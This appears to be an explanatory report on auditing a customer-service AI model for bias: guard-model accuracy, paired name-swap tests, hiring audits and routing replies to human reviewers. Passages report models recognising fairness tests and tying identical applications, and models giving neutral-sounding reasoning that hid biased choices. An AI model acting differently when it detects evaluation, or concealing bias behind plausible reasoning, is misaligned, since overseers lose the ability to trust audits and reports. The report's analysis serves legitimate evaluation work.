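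Iris Content Guard had an advantage on the test because its makers built the test around the policy they had trained it on. On ten public benchmarks, after the researchers removed items whose labels conflicted with that policy, the best general-purpose reasoning model scored slightly higher than Iris on average. Many models exceeded 95% F1 on several of those benchmarks, which are becoming too easy to distinguish between strong detectors. None of the 14 categories is devoted to stereotypes, although one covers hate and harassment.

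A detector with 93.2% recall at the 5% limit would still give the invented company nearly 5,000 false alarms a day. The company's ordinary customer replies should be easier to judge than a benchmark with deliberately borderline cases, so the assumed specificity of 98% is plausible, but the company can confirm it only by testing on its own replies. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to choose thresholds on a labelled sample of their own conversations.

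Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), who had no guard model of their own in the comparison, tested 18 guard models on 5,000 conversations in English and Chinese in *TRACE*. On the final replies, F1 was 35% for the original Llama Guard, 58% for the larger ShieldGemma, 66% for the 8B version of Llama Guard 3, 81% for gpt-oss-safeguard, 84% for the largest Qwen3Guard and 86% for YuFeng-XGuard, the best model. ShieldGemma's errors were mostly false alarms, while those of Llama Guard 3 and gpt-oss-safeguard were mostly missed violations. Three large language models supplied most of the reference labels by majority vote, so the results partly measure agreement with other models.

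Wu and colleagues also tested whether the guard models that explain their verdicts could identify the passages that justified the reference label. On final replies, the best score for overlap between the explanations and those passages was under 14%. This measure penalises explanations that paraphrase the text instead of quoting it, but such a low score gives little reason to trust a guard model to show a reviewer where the problem is.

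Guard models also disagree with each other. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) ran three of them on more than 300,000 sentences from the web. Cohen's kappa between Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard was only 0.30. Much of this disagreement probably reflects different policies, since Llama Guard 3 often flagged sentences over privacy and intellectual property. A company that uses a guard model's default categories also adopts the developer's policy.

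### Where detectors go wrong most often

Detectors can be biased themselves. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, explains that identity terms can become false signals of toxicity when they appear too often in the abusive examples used for training. The review also describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on five datasets.

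Guard models have not clearly solved this problem. Stranisci and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 flagged 38% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 22% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 30% of sentences that mentioned women and 19% of those that mentioned men. Qwen3Guard showed gaps in the same directions. However, at least one older filter had already flagged each of these sentences, often for sexual vocabulary, so the sentences about each group may have differed in subject. The gaps therefore do not measure how often a guard model would flag sentences that differed only in the group mentioned.

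The same study reports that human annotators would keep 91.3% of the text the guard models flagged. That figure needs even more caution because it comes from two students judging 500 sentences, chosen partly because the automated systems gave conflicting results on them. The students were also deciding whether to remove each sentence from training data, and someone might keep a sentence there that would be unacceptable in a reply to a customer.

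Dialect can also hide harmful content from a filter. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the prompt filters of image generators on five varieties of English, including Indian and Jamaican English. It found that the filters responded to features of the dialect instead of the meaning, and that changing only the syntax could let the same content through. A customer-service assistant writes mostly standard English, so for the company this risk is greatest when a reply quotes a customer or adapts to her way of writing.

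An overall accuracy figure can hide such a bias. Suppose 2,000 of the company's acceptable replies mention a disability and the detector wrongly flags 10% of them. Those 200 replies are among the 1,990 daily false alarms, and overall specificity is still 98%. If flagged replies wait for a reviewer, disabled customers wait longer than others, which is the kind of unequal treatment the tool was meant to prevent. The company can detect the bias by measuring specificity separately for replies that mention different groups.

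Bias without offensive words is harder to detect. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically missed implicit hate speech, which depends on background knowledge, but labelled some counterspeech as hateful. *DyMT-ESB* (2026) had one model chat with others without openly stating any stereotype, then filtered the conversations with ShieldGemma. Biased replies remained. A filter could also miss a reply such as "At your age the app may be confusing".

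A guard model can also report changes in bias that did not happen. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) used Llama Guard 3 to detect whether compressing a model had changed its replies from unbiased to biased or the reverse. A check found that Llama Guard 3 was right 88% of the time when it reported no change, but perhaps half of the changes it reported were not real.

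Automatic scorers often do worse in languages other than English, but not always. Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. The small guard models in *AfriGuard* (2026) did better on English than on African languages, even though their training data included both. But 17 of the 18 guard models that Wu and colleagues tested had higher F1 scores on Chinese replies than on English ones. A company that serves customers in several languages needs a labelled sample in each.

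Detectors can also fail on specialist subjects, where a reply can be harmful without being rude. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on conversations about finance, medicine and law. In one, a user asks how to question potential jurors so as to exclude those with diverse viewpoints, and the model replies with ordinary-looking advice on jury selection. On such replies, Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service each had an F1 score of 0.6%, and ShieldGemma 9.3%. The near-zero scores mainly reflect the limited scope of toxicity classifiers, which are not designed to detect the fraud or unqualified advice involved in many of the violations. Llama Guard 3 reached 84.2%, and the researchers' own model, trained on similar material, reached 92.7%. A bank or hospital that chose a detector for how well it catches insults could miss most of the violations that matter in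 its field.

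## Testing for bias that shows only across many outputs

The invented company's count of 500 violations a day leaves out unequal treatment, which a reviewer can't see in a single reply. Reading a random sample of released replies isn't enough to establish it either. If the assistant offered a £5 credit to more of the men than the women in the sample who complained about late parcels, the reason may be that the men's parcels were later.

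A paired test removes that doubt by sending the same complaint twice with only the name changed. Economists have long tested employers this way, sending them fictitious job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) cite one such experiment in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. Across more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

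### Running a paired test

The tester first chooses a marker of group membership, such as a name, a pronoun or a dialect. If only one name represents each group, a difference in the outputs might come from the name rather than the group, so testers use many names. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 different full names for each group in their audit.

An audit that compares names has to keep everything else the same, which is difficult. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, reworded the instructions for part of a hiring audit and found a raw gap of 0.32 against Black applicants. But in that part of the audit, the Black and White names were on different applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01.

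Because replies also vary from run to run, the tester generates many pairs and runs some prompts twice with nothing changed. Keita and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to suggest jobs for male and female versions of the same résumés. The top-five lists overlapped by an average of 0.37, on a scale where 1 means identical. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much two lists for an identical résumé overlap, so the researchers also repeated some prompts unchanged.

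Finally, scorers should rate the replies blind. Software can mask the names and pronouns and shuffle the replies so that the scorers' expectations about men and women don't affect their judgement. The tester then compares the two scores within each pair.

### A worked example

Suppose the company sends the assistant 1,000 different complaints about late parcels, each one twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. The company then records whether each draft offers a credit.

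| | Woman offered a credit | Woman offered none |
|---|---|---|
| Man offered a credit | 400 | 90 |
| Man offered none | 60 | 450 |

In 850 pairs both versions got the same result. McNemar's test uses only the other 150 and asks whether they split more unevenly than chance would explain. If names had no effect, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favour the man or the woman, so about 75 would fall on each side. With b = 90 pairs favouring only the man and c = 60 favouring only the woman, the statistic is:

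χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 30² / 150 = 6.0

If names had no effect, a statistic at least this large would occur about 1.4% of the time (p ≈ 0.014). *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) uses a slightly more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. Here it would give 5.6 (p ≈ 0.018).

The test assumes the pairs are independent. If the company had sent 50 complaints 20 times each, a few unusual complaints could account for most of the imbalance. Gao and colleagues made four pairs from each job advert, so they calculated their margins of error by resampling whole adverts instead of single pairs.

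### Deciding whether a difference matters

In the example, the assistant offers a credit to 49% of men and 46% of women, a gap of 3 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 5.4. The size of the gap can't be judged from the p-value alone, because the p-value also depends on the number of pairs. If only the man got the credit in 9 of 100 pairs and only the woman in 6, the gap would also be 3 points, but p would be 0.44. If those counts were 7,650 and 7,350 out of 100,000 pairs, the test statistic would be 6.0, as in the example, but the gap would be only 0.3 points.

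Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment practice, a selection process is suspect if any group's success rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The company would pass, since women's rate of 46% is 94% of men's 49%, yet for every 1,000 women who complained, about 30 fewer would get a credit than if they had written under men's names. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, note that the 80% threshold rests on legal precedent and tradition, and that no evidence shows it identifies unfairness better than 70% or 90% would. They also reviewed fairness evaluations of hiring tools and found that 75% of the results had no estimate of variability. The company would be safer deciding before the test how large a gap it will tolerate, and reporting the interval as well as the gap.

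A margin chosen in advance also helps to interpret a test that finds no bias. Vohra and Ravikiran set theirs at 0.067 places in a ranking of candidates, the largest ranking penalty for a minority group in an earlier study of charitable aid. In hiring, their data ruled out any penalty above 0.052 places. In lending and medical triage, the smallest penalties they could detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places, so a penalty of the earlier size could have gone unnoticed. To check their analysis, they also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings. The analysis reliably recovered disparities of 0.25 and above, but could not distinguish the smallest ones from zero.

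Running many tests makes a false alarm more likely. A company that makes 14 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 51% chance of at least one even if its assistant treats everyone alike. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of comparisons, which gives a threshold of 0.0036 here. The p-value of 0.014 in the example would not meet that threshold. The same problem arises if the company repeats the test after every change to the model or its instructions. A sensible response to a suspicious result is to rerun the test on fresh complaints.

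### What audits of hiring have found

Most of the large paired tests of language models concern hiring, so they are only indirect evidence for a company that uses a model to answer customers. Their results also differ on which groups benefit.

Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of job applications each and asked whether to invite the candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, invited candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. It invited only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction. Most later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

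Two other audits had similar results. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) had nine models choose between equally qualified candidates. Several models chose White men least often, while GPT-5 was close to even. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, describes a test in which 11 models rated women and minority applicants slightly higher than White men.

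However, Keita and colleagues found an advantage for men. They had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions that varied by gender and ethnic group. Every model gave the male versions higher average estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%, whether it was told to act as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. But the male and female versions also used different wording, such as "decisive" for a man and "empathetic" for a woman. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four of the models, the researchers varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while the male name, title and pronouns raised it significantly in only four.

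Part of the conflict therefore comes from what the researchers changed. Differences in the models and the questions may also contribute, since a model could recommend more women for interviews and still suggest lower pay for them. Both audits found that GPT-3.5 favoured men.

The gaps may be smaller in the newest models. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, and made 36 planned comparisons across hiring, lending and triage. None showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. For example, the models rated Black job applicants only 0.047 points higher than White ones on a five-point scale. The advantage of being listed first was about as large as any group difference the researchers measured, so a company that asks a model to rank people should shuffle the list.

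*BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models in 12 languages whether they agreed with claims about work, and then with the same claims with the two sides swapped. All ten leaned towards female managers, older workers and remote work. The researchers treat the gender and age preferences as potential bias, because equal-employment law protects those groups, but they regard the leaning towards remote work as only a preference. Agreement with a general claim is weak evidence of how a model would treat a particular applicant.

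In all of these audits, the model judges a person described by someone else. Abeliuk and Alarcón (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, argue that this leaves out unequal treatment of the user who is asking. A customer who writes to the company is that user, so OpenAI's tests with users' names are a closer example for the company to follow.

### How realistic context changes the result

A model that passes a simple test may fail a more realistic one. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, first gave models short hiring prompts that warned against discrimination and found little bias. They then kept the warning and added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed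 by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they gave neutral-sounding justifications, so a reviewer reading them would not have noticed the bias.

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently. But Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so their result doesn't show that current models would pass if the prompts included realistic detail.

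Context can also change which group benefits. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the wording of job adverts. Inclusive language led models to favour non-White candidates over White ones, while language about cultural fit disadvantaged non-White candidates.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models identical applications side by side under different names, the models ranked them all equal every time. In a separate session, the models described these requests as fairness or bias tests in 89% of their open answers. The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that they were hiding a preference. A test with identical applications can't show how models would rank applications of varying quality. When the applications did vary in quality,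 only 2% of the open answers mentioned a fairness test.

The company can avoid much of this by using its own past complaints, giving the assistant its usual instructions, and putting each version in a separate conversation. It should also check that the assistant responds to relevant differences. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, audited eight AI platforms and found that several of the apparently unbiased ones could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant work experience. An assistant that never offered anyone a credit would pass every paired test of names. Pairs in which one parcel is a day late and the other three weeks late would expose this failure.

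### Tools for finding what to test

A paired test can detect only a bias that somebody has thought to test for. Several tools help people find more biases to test for, often with a second language model as an assistant.

AdaTest, from 2022, has a model suggest new test sentences similar to those an auditor has already saved. The auditor discards the poor ones, checks how the audited system handles the rest, and sorts them into topics. The suggesting model then uses these topics for its next suggestions. Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, extended the tool into AdaTest++, which lets auditors ask for tests in plain words, see all their topics in a tree, and mark a result "Not sure". The researchers also watched six experts at work and turned their strategies into reusable requests. One of these has the model fill the gaps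 in a template such as "{insert pronoun} was a {insert profession}", which is close to writing a paired test.

Six employees of a technology company then tried AdaTest++ for half an hour each. Three looked for identity-based bias in a system that labels text as positive, negative or neutral, and three looked for wrong answers from a chatbot built on GPT-3. They found an average of 0.83 failures a minute. The assistant model generated 80% of the failures in the bias task and 64% in the chatbot task. In one failure, the labelling system rated "He was born into a wealthy family" positive and "He was born into a poor family" negative. The chatbot auditors drew their early ideas mostly from their own experience, then relied increasingly on the assistant's suggestions. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many failures the same people would have found without help. The number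 of failures is also a poor measure of how serious they are.

Later tools use models for more of the work. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), a language model scores candidate questions by how much unrequested bias they draw out, and people verify the final set. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow in which AI agents suggest scenarios, point out possible failures and draft the auditor's report. Another agent combines many auditors' findings for the company's staff to review. The workflow builds on the idea that ordinary users can notice harms that developers miss. *WeAudit* (2025) also supports this idea with a system for user-led audits. Its design guidelines come from a user study of the system and interviews with industry practitioners.

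Side-by-side viewers help with a different job, such as deciding whether to switch models. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) presents a Google tool that lists two models' replies to each prompt next to each other and summarises when, why and how they differ. The company could use the same layout to compare one model's replies to men and women.

Once a search has found hundreds of differences, someone must decide which to investigate. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, asked 500 Americans to do this. The researchers had GPT-5.4 play characters of different races, genders and political views in everyday situations, and collected 506 cases in which the groups behaved differently. They retried scenarios that showed no difference, so the number doesn't indicate how common bias is. Participants then saw pairs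 of cases from a subset of 306 and chose which case in each pair deserved review more.

Participants judging the same pair agreed only 52.9% of the time, when chance would give 50%. But combining their choices set 70 cases apart as clearly higher or lower priority, compared with an average of 17 when the researchers shuffled the choices at random. Participants gave more weight to high stakes and to cases in which every member of a group acted alike. They sometimes passed over a stereotype because they believed it. For example, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look scared, but another thought that it "definitely fits". A crowd can therefore suggest what to investigate, but a low ranking is poor evidence that a case is harmless.

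### Imperfect markers and conflicting measures

Names are imperfect markers because they also suggest a person's education, income and citizenship, so a difference between two lists of names may partly be a response to class. The model may also fail to identify the group a name is meant to signal. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the ethnic group of candidates from full profiles, which included memberships and languages as well as names. The models gave the intended answer at least 98.5% of the time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates, but only 48% for Native American candidates and 8% for White ones, mostly because they answered that the group could not be determined. If a paired test finds no difference, the company should check whether the model can identify the group from the marker, and try other markers such as dialect or a stated identity.

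A model can also look fair by one measure and unfair by another. When Castleman and colleagues gave models candidates with unequal qualifications, the models overrated the weaker candidate at similar rates across groups. When the candidates were equally qualified and their résumés stated race and gender, the models picked White men over their equals 14% of the time, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups.

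Even a system that makes no mistakes can produce such a conflict. Suppose the company refunds damaged goods only if the customer sends a photograph, and 60% of younger customers send one but only 40% of older customers do. If the assistant applies this rule without error to both groups, a paired test that changes only the customer's age will show no difference. But older customers will get refunds at two-thirds of the younger customers' rate, which fails the four-fifths rule. The assistant could equalise the rates only by breaking the refund rule for some customers. The company could instead change the refund rule, for example by accepting a description of the damage over the phone.

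## Choosing which outputs a person checks

A paired test can show the company what to change in its assistant or its refund rule, but someone still has to catch individual bad replies before they go out. At the middle threshold, the detector flags 2,440 of the 100,000 daily replies, and reviewers read those. This is one form of routing, which means deciding which outputs go to a reviewer and which the software handles alone.

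### Five ways to combine a model with reviewers

Thomas and colleagues, who work at Google, describe five ways to combine a language model with the people who moderate users' comments.

| Combination | What the model does | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Removes clearly acceptable texts from the reviewers' queue | A violation with a low score never reaches a person |
| Escalating | Acts at once on clear violations | It blocks acceptable text that nobody has read |
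| Deciding alone | Settles every case | Both of the errors above, with no reviewer to notice either |
| Checking verdicts | Judges the same text as the reviewer and calls in another reviewer if they disagree | A mistake that model and reviewer share goes unnoticed |
| Assisting | Highlights passages or explains a possible violation | The reviewer agrees with the model when it is wrong |

The company already uses filtering, since 97,560 unflagged replies go out unread every day. Adding escalation with the same detector would be unwise, because even at the high threshold, 398 of the 748 replies that the software blocked would be acceptable. Thomas and colleagues advise organisations that let a model decide alone not to send appeals back to the same model.

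### What Google's tests found

The researchers tested these combinations with PaLM 2, which is now several generations old, on 50,000 English comments. Google's human raters had found that 40,000 broke one of four policies (on hate speech, violent extremism, harassment and election misinformation) and 10,000 broke none. The researchers scored each comment by the probability the model gave to a "Yes" verdict, so they could use one prompt for several combinations by changing the threshold. With its best prompt for each policy, the model agreed with the human raters on 90% to 99% of comments.

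For each policy, they then simulated a queue in which half the comments were violations. A filter that kept at least 95% of the violations in the queue could remove 85% to 99% of the acceptable comments, depending on the policy. When the filter had to keep 99% of the violations, the lowest of these figures fell to 54.5%. Escalation at 95% precision caught from 49% of the violations (for harassment) to nearly all of them (for election misinformation). For hate speech and harassment, no threshold reached 99% precision.

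The precision figures would not apply to the invented company. For hate speech, the model escalated 60.6% of violations at 95.2% precision, which implies that it also escalated about 3% of acceptable comments. At those rates, it would block 303 violations and about 3,040 acceptable replies a day on the company's traffic, so its precision would be 9%.

To test verdict checking, the researchers looked at the 7.4% of decisions on which the model and the human raters disagreed. They reread 400 of these comments and sided with the rater on 48% and with the model on 42%. They couldn't decide the rest without more context. The researchers were not trained raters, but the near-even split suggests that a disagreement is a good reason to ask for another opinion, but not to overrule the reviewer.

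Google also tried filtering on a live queue of comments that users had reported under more than 20 policies. About 90% of these reports were wrong. For 30 days, the model classified a random sample of 2,700 items alongside the human raters, without affecting what happened to the items. It could have removed 41.5% of the items from the queue while keeping 95.1% of the violations. If 10% of the sample were violations, the filter would have wrongly removed about 13 of the 270, and violations would have made up 16% of the remaining items.

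By the same arithmetic, the filter removed only about 46% of the acceptable items, compared with at least 85% in the simulation. The live test was harder because one prompt had to cover every policy, and the researchers had broadened the rules so that the model would miss little. In their earlier tests, combining four policies in one prompt had cut accuracy by up to 13.7 percentage points. The model was also less accurate on longer comments. Half the comments in the collection had 11 words or fewer, so a typical customer-service reply would be long by comparison.

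A separate trial tested whether highlighting the model's keywords in the text helps raters. Volunteers used the feature for two weeks, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those from the previous two weeks. Each period covered more than 500 items. Recall rose by 9 percentage points and precision by 11, with no significant change in the time taken. These large gains suggest that highlighting helps, but the size of its effect is uncertain because nobody assigned raters or items at random. The raters may have improved with practice, the later items may have been easier, and volunteers may make better use of the feature than colleagues who didn't ask for it.

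The study also puts the cost of a human judgement at about $0.08 and a model's at roughly a hundredth of that, but the model's figure is the price of processing 1,000 characters with the smaller version of PaLM 2, and a prompt containing several policies is much longer. Elsewhere the researchers estimate that the larger version would cost $762 to judge 50,000 comments with one prompt for all four policies, or $1,137 with a separate prompt for each. Paying people $0.08 per comment would cost $4,000, so on these figures the model was about four to five times cheaper.

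### Later deployments

There is still little public evidence from live systems. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) surveyed 14 sources on moderation and abuse. Four gave evidence on speed, cost or efficiency, and only one had first-hand evidence about the people involved.

Companies have used filtering to discard most content before further review. In the video moderation system described in *Filter-And-Refine* (2025), a first model discarded 97.5% of the traffic and passed the rest to a second model. In a live comparison on 12 types of problem, moderation actions rose by 41% on average. This increase is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how many violations were among the discarded videos.

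*Self-Evolving LLMs via Continual Instruction Tuning* (2025) describes software at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, that approves or rejects content when its model is confident enough and escalates the rest to a person. In an offline test on one video platform, a new training method increased the share of content that skipped human review by 15.3%. That figure measures saved labour, and it could rise just because the model became more confident in its mistakes.

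The largest change is at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In March, the company announced that AI would take over work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content, while people would keep making the riskiest decisions, including those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police (Meta, 2026). By June, AI was doing half of the company's content review, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*.

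In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the new systems often missed nuance, especially outside English, and removed posts they shouldn't have. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes the company's reply that its latest tests show 13% fewer mistakes than humans make and 10% more violations found. Both accounts could be true, because the average can improve while decisions in smaller languages get worse. Meta's figures come from its own tests, and the employees' evidence is individual cases.

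### Sending people the uncertain cases

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software decides the easy cases and passes the hard ones to people, along with the model's reasons. The simplest way to find the hard cases is to set two score thresholds. The software releases replies that score below the lower threshold, blocks those that score above the upper one, and sends those in between to a reviewer.

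Learning to defer is a more ambitious approach, in which the system learns from past cases when to decide by itself and when to hand over to a person. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces it to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. What matters is whether a person would do better, which is a different question from whether the model is unsure. Let m be the chance that the model is wrong about a text, h the chance that a reviewer would be wrong about it, C the cost of a mistake and R the cost of a review. Sending the text to a reviewer pays if:

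(m − h) × C > R

Suppose a mistake costs the company £20 and a review costs £1. A review then saves money on average only if the reviewer's chance of error is more than 5 percentage points below the model's. If the model is wrong about ambiguous jokes 30% of the time and reviewers 28% of the time, reviewing the jokes wastes money, however unsure the model is. The gap can exceed 5 points in practice. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check the 280 factual claims about which a model was least confident, and the people were right on 71.3% and the model on 60.5%.

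In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small second model to predict whether a moderation model's verdict was correct. The predictor uses the probabilities of the possible answers, the moderation model's stated confidence, and a flag for missing evidence or an unclear policy. The flag is also useful on its own, because a senior reviewer can deal with missing evidence, while an unclear policy should go back to its author. In a test on about 900 judgements by GPT-4o-mini, 150 of them wrong, the predictor sent 148 of the judgements to reviewers, compared with 331 for the best simple confidence rule.

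The reported savings are too high, however. The paper says the predictor cuts the total cost from $127 with no review to $38, but it prices a review at about 64% of a mistake, so the 148 reviews alone would cost about $80. The formula subtracts each avoided mistake twice. Subtracting it once gives an estimated total of about $118, based on the paper's accuracy figures, a saving of 7%. The formula also assumes that reviewers correct every mistake they receive. If they corrected only 80%, the total would be about $136, more than the cost with no review. Routing would save more where a mistake costs many times as much as a review, as a demeaning reply to a customer probably does.

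Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, point out another weakness of fixed thresholds, which is that an average score can hide how much individual texts vary. For example, replies that quote a customer's angry message might nearly always be acceptable but occasionally be dreadful. Reviewing those could do more good than reviewing replies that are all slightly curt.

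A fixed threshold also doesn't adjust to how busy the reviewers are. If a courier strike doubled the number of complaints, the number of flagged replies would double too, and customers would wait. Lykouris and Weng propose sending a text to a reviewer only if the expected benefit outweighs the delay it would cause, which they estimate from the number of similar texts already waiting. This did better than fixed rules in their simulations. Before adopting this method, managers should understand that the company would release more doubtful replies unread on busy days.

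### How confident mistakes escape

Routing by confidence doesn't catch violations that the model confidently passes. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested models on about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful. All six general-purpose models in the test were overconfident. Hu then calculated what each model's error rate would be if people checked the half of the texts it was least confident about and the model decided the rest. Gemma 2 9B's error rate would fall from 17.3% on the full set to 8.4% on the remaining half. OLMo 2 7B's would fall from 32.2% to only 24.7%. OLMo had missed 54% of the harmful texts, including "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur.

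A common way to correct overconfidence is to rescale the model's confidence scores so that, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. In Hu's tests, rescaling made the scores far more accurate but left the texts in the same order, so if the company sends its reviewers the 2,440 least certain replies, they will read the same ones as before. Hu tested small models from 2024, and current ones may rank their errors better, but a company can find out only by having people read some of the texts that its model passes with confidence.

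The detector's confident mistakes also tend to persist. Reviewers' verdicts often become its training data, and Lykouris and Weng note that this data covers only the texts sent for review. If the detector always gives "At your age the app may be confusing" a low score, no reviewer labels the sentence and the detector never learns that it breaks the rule. They propose sending reviewers some texts mainly because the labels would improve later decisions. To protect reviewers' time, they allow only one such text in the queue at once. They assume that reviewers always label texts correctly, but the disagreements over written rules make this doubtful.

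### What the detector and reviewers catch together

A violation gets corrected only if the detector flags it and the reviewer then recognises it. Suppose reviewers recognise 80% of the 450 violations that the detector flags each day at the middle threshold:

- violations corrected: 0.80 × 450 = 360
- violations that get through: 500 − 360 = 140
- combined catch rate: 360 / 500 = 72%

Of the 140 violations that get through, the detector missed 50 and the reviewers passed 90. A company that advertised its detector's 90% recall would therefore considerably overstate its protection. The reviewers' 80% rate has to be measured on flagged replies in ordinary work, because reviewers might score higher in a training exercise where half the examples are violations than on a queue where more than four in five flags are false alarms.

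Training reviewers could correct more violations than lowering the threshold. Moving from the middle threshold to the lower one raises the number of flagged violations from 450 to 480 and the number corrected from 360 to 384, but reviewers must read 3,015 more replies a day to correct the additional 24. If the extra reading made them hurry and their recall fell from 80% to 75%, they would correct 360, the same as before. Training that raised their recall to 90% at the middle threshold would correct 405 without flagging more replies. Better reviewing alone could not raise that total above 450, because reviewers see only the violations that are flagged.

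Reviewers also make the opposite mistake of changing or blocking acceptable replies. If they do this to 5% of the 1,990 false alarms, users get a worse reply or none at all about 100 times a day.

### Score, severity, user reports and random draws

Few methods would catch more violations with 2,440 reviews a day than routing by score. It sends reviewers 450 violations, while a random sample of the same size would contain about 12. But a score reflects only how likely a violation is, and the company also cares how much harm it would do.

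Routing by severity ranks replies by the probability of a violation multiplied by its harm. Suppose a company rates the harm of a mild stereotype as 1 and that of a refund refused because of a customer's age as 20. A reply with a 60% chance of containing the stereotype gets a priority of 0.6, and one with a 10% chance of wrongly refusing the refund gets 2. Ranking by probability alone would put the stereotype first. The drawbacks are that someone has to choose the harm ratings and the detector may not identify the type of violation. A practical shortcut is to rank flagged replies by what they do, for instance by giving priority to any that refuse money. Meta's decision to keep people on account appeals and police reports follows similar reasoning.

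User reports can draw on facts about the customer's own case that aren't in the text, but they come only after the customer has read the reply. Only about 10% of the user reports in Google's queue were correct, compared with 18% of the company's flags. Reports also reveal little about false alarms, because customers never see the better draft that a reviewer blocked and so can't object to the decision, whereas someone whose post is removed from Facebook can appeal.

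Random sampling catches few violations, but it is the only one of these methods that gives every reply a known chance of review. The company can use it to estimate how many violations the detector and customers both miss, and to get labels for replies that the detector confidently passes. The sample has to be fairly large. If 50 of 97,560 unflagged replies are violations, a reviewer who reads 200 of them at random every day would find about three violations a month.

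## What the review screen should show

Suppose the detector flags the draft reply "At your age the app may be confusing, so I've posted you a paper form." The reviewer needs to see the conversation, because the company's rule allows this sentence if the customer mentioned trouble with the app. The screen could also highlight the words "At your age" and show the policy clause and evidence such as the customer's earlier messages. It could also show conclusions, such as the detector's score, a guard model's verdict and reasons, or other reviewers' opinions.

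A screen can show all of this at once, reveal the conclusions only after the reviewer has decided, or show them only when the reviewer asks. In every case, the reviewer still knows that the detector flagged the reply, but this is only weak evidence of a problem because most of the company's flags are false alarms.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared ten versions of a review screen for checking facts, not bias or toxicity. Online raters and an AI fact-checker judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. Specially trained raters supplied the correct labels. The fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence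 was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 24 of 30 usable runs called a sentence accurate, confidence was 80%.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote among several raters. The AI was much less accurate when its confidence was low, so the researchers kept its verdict only when confidence was above 62% and used the raters' majority vote for the other 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the raters of those sentences could also see the AI's search results and evidence, but not its reasoning or verdict, accuracy reached 91.3%.

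Both gains may be overstated. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so it might work less well on new ones. Some of the raters included in the 91.3% figure had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

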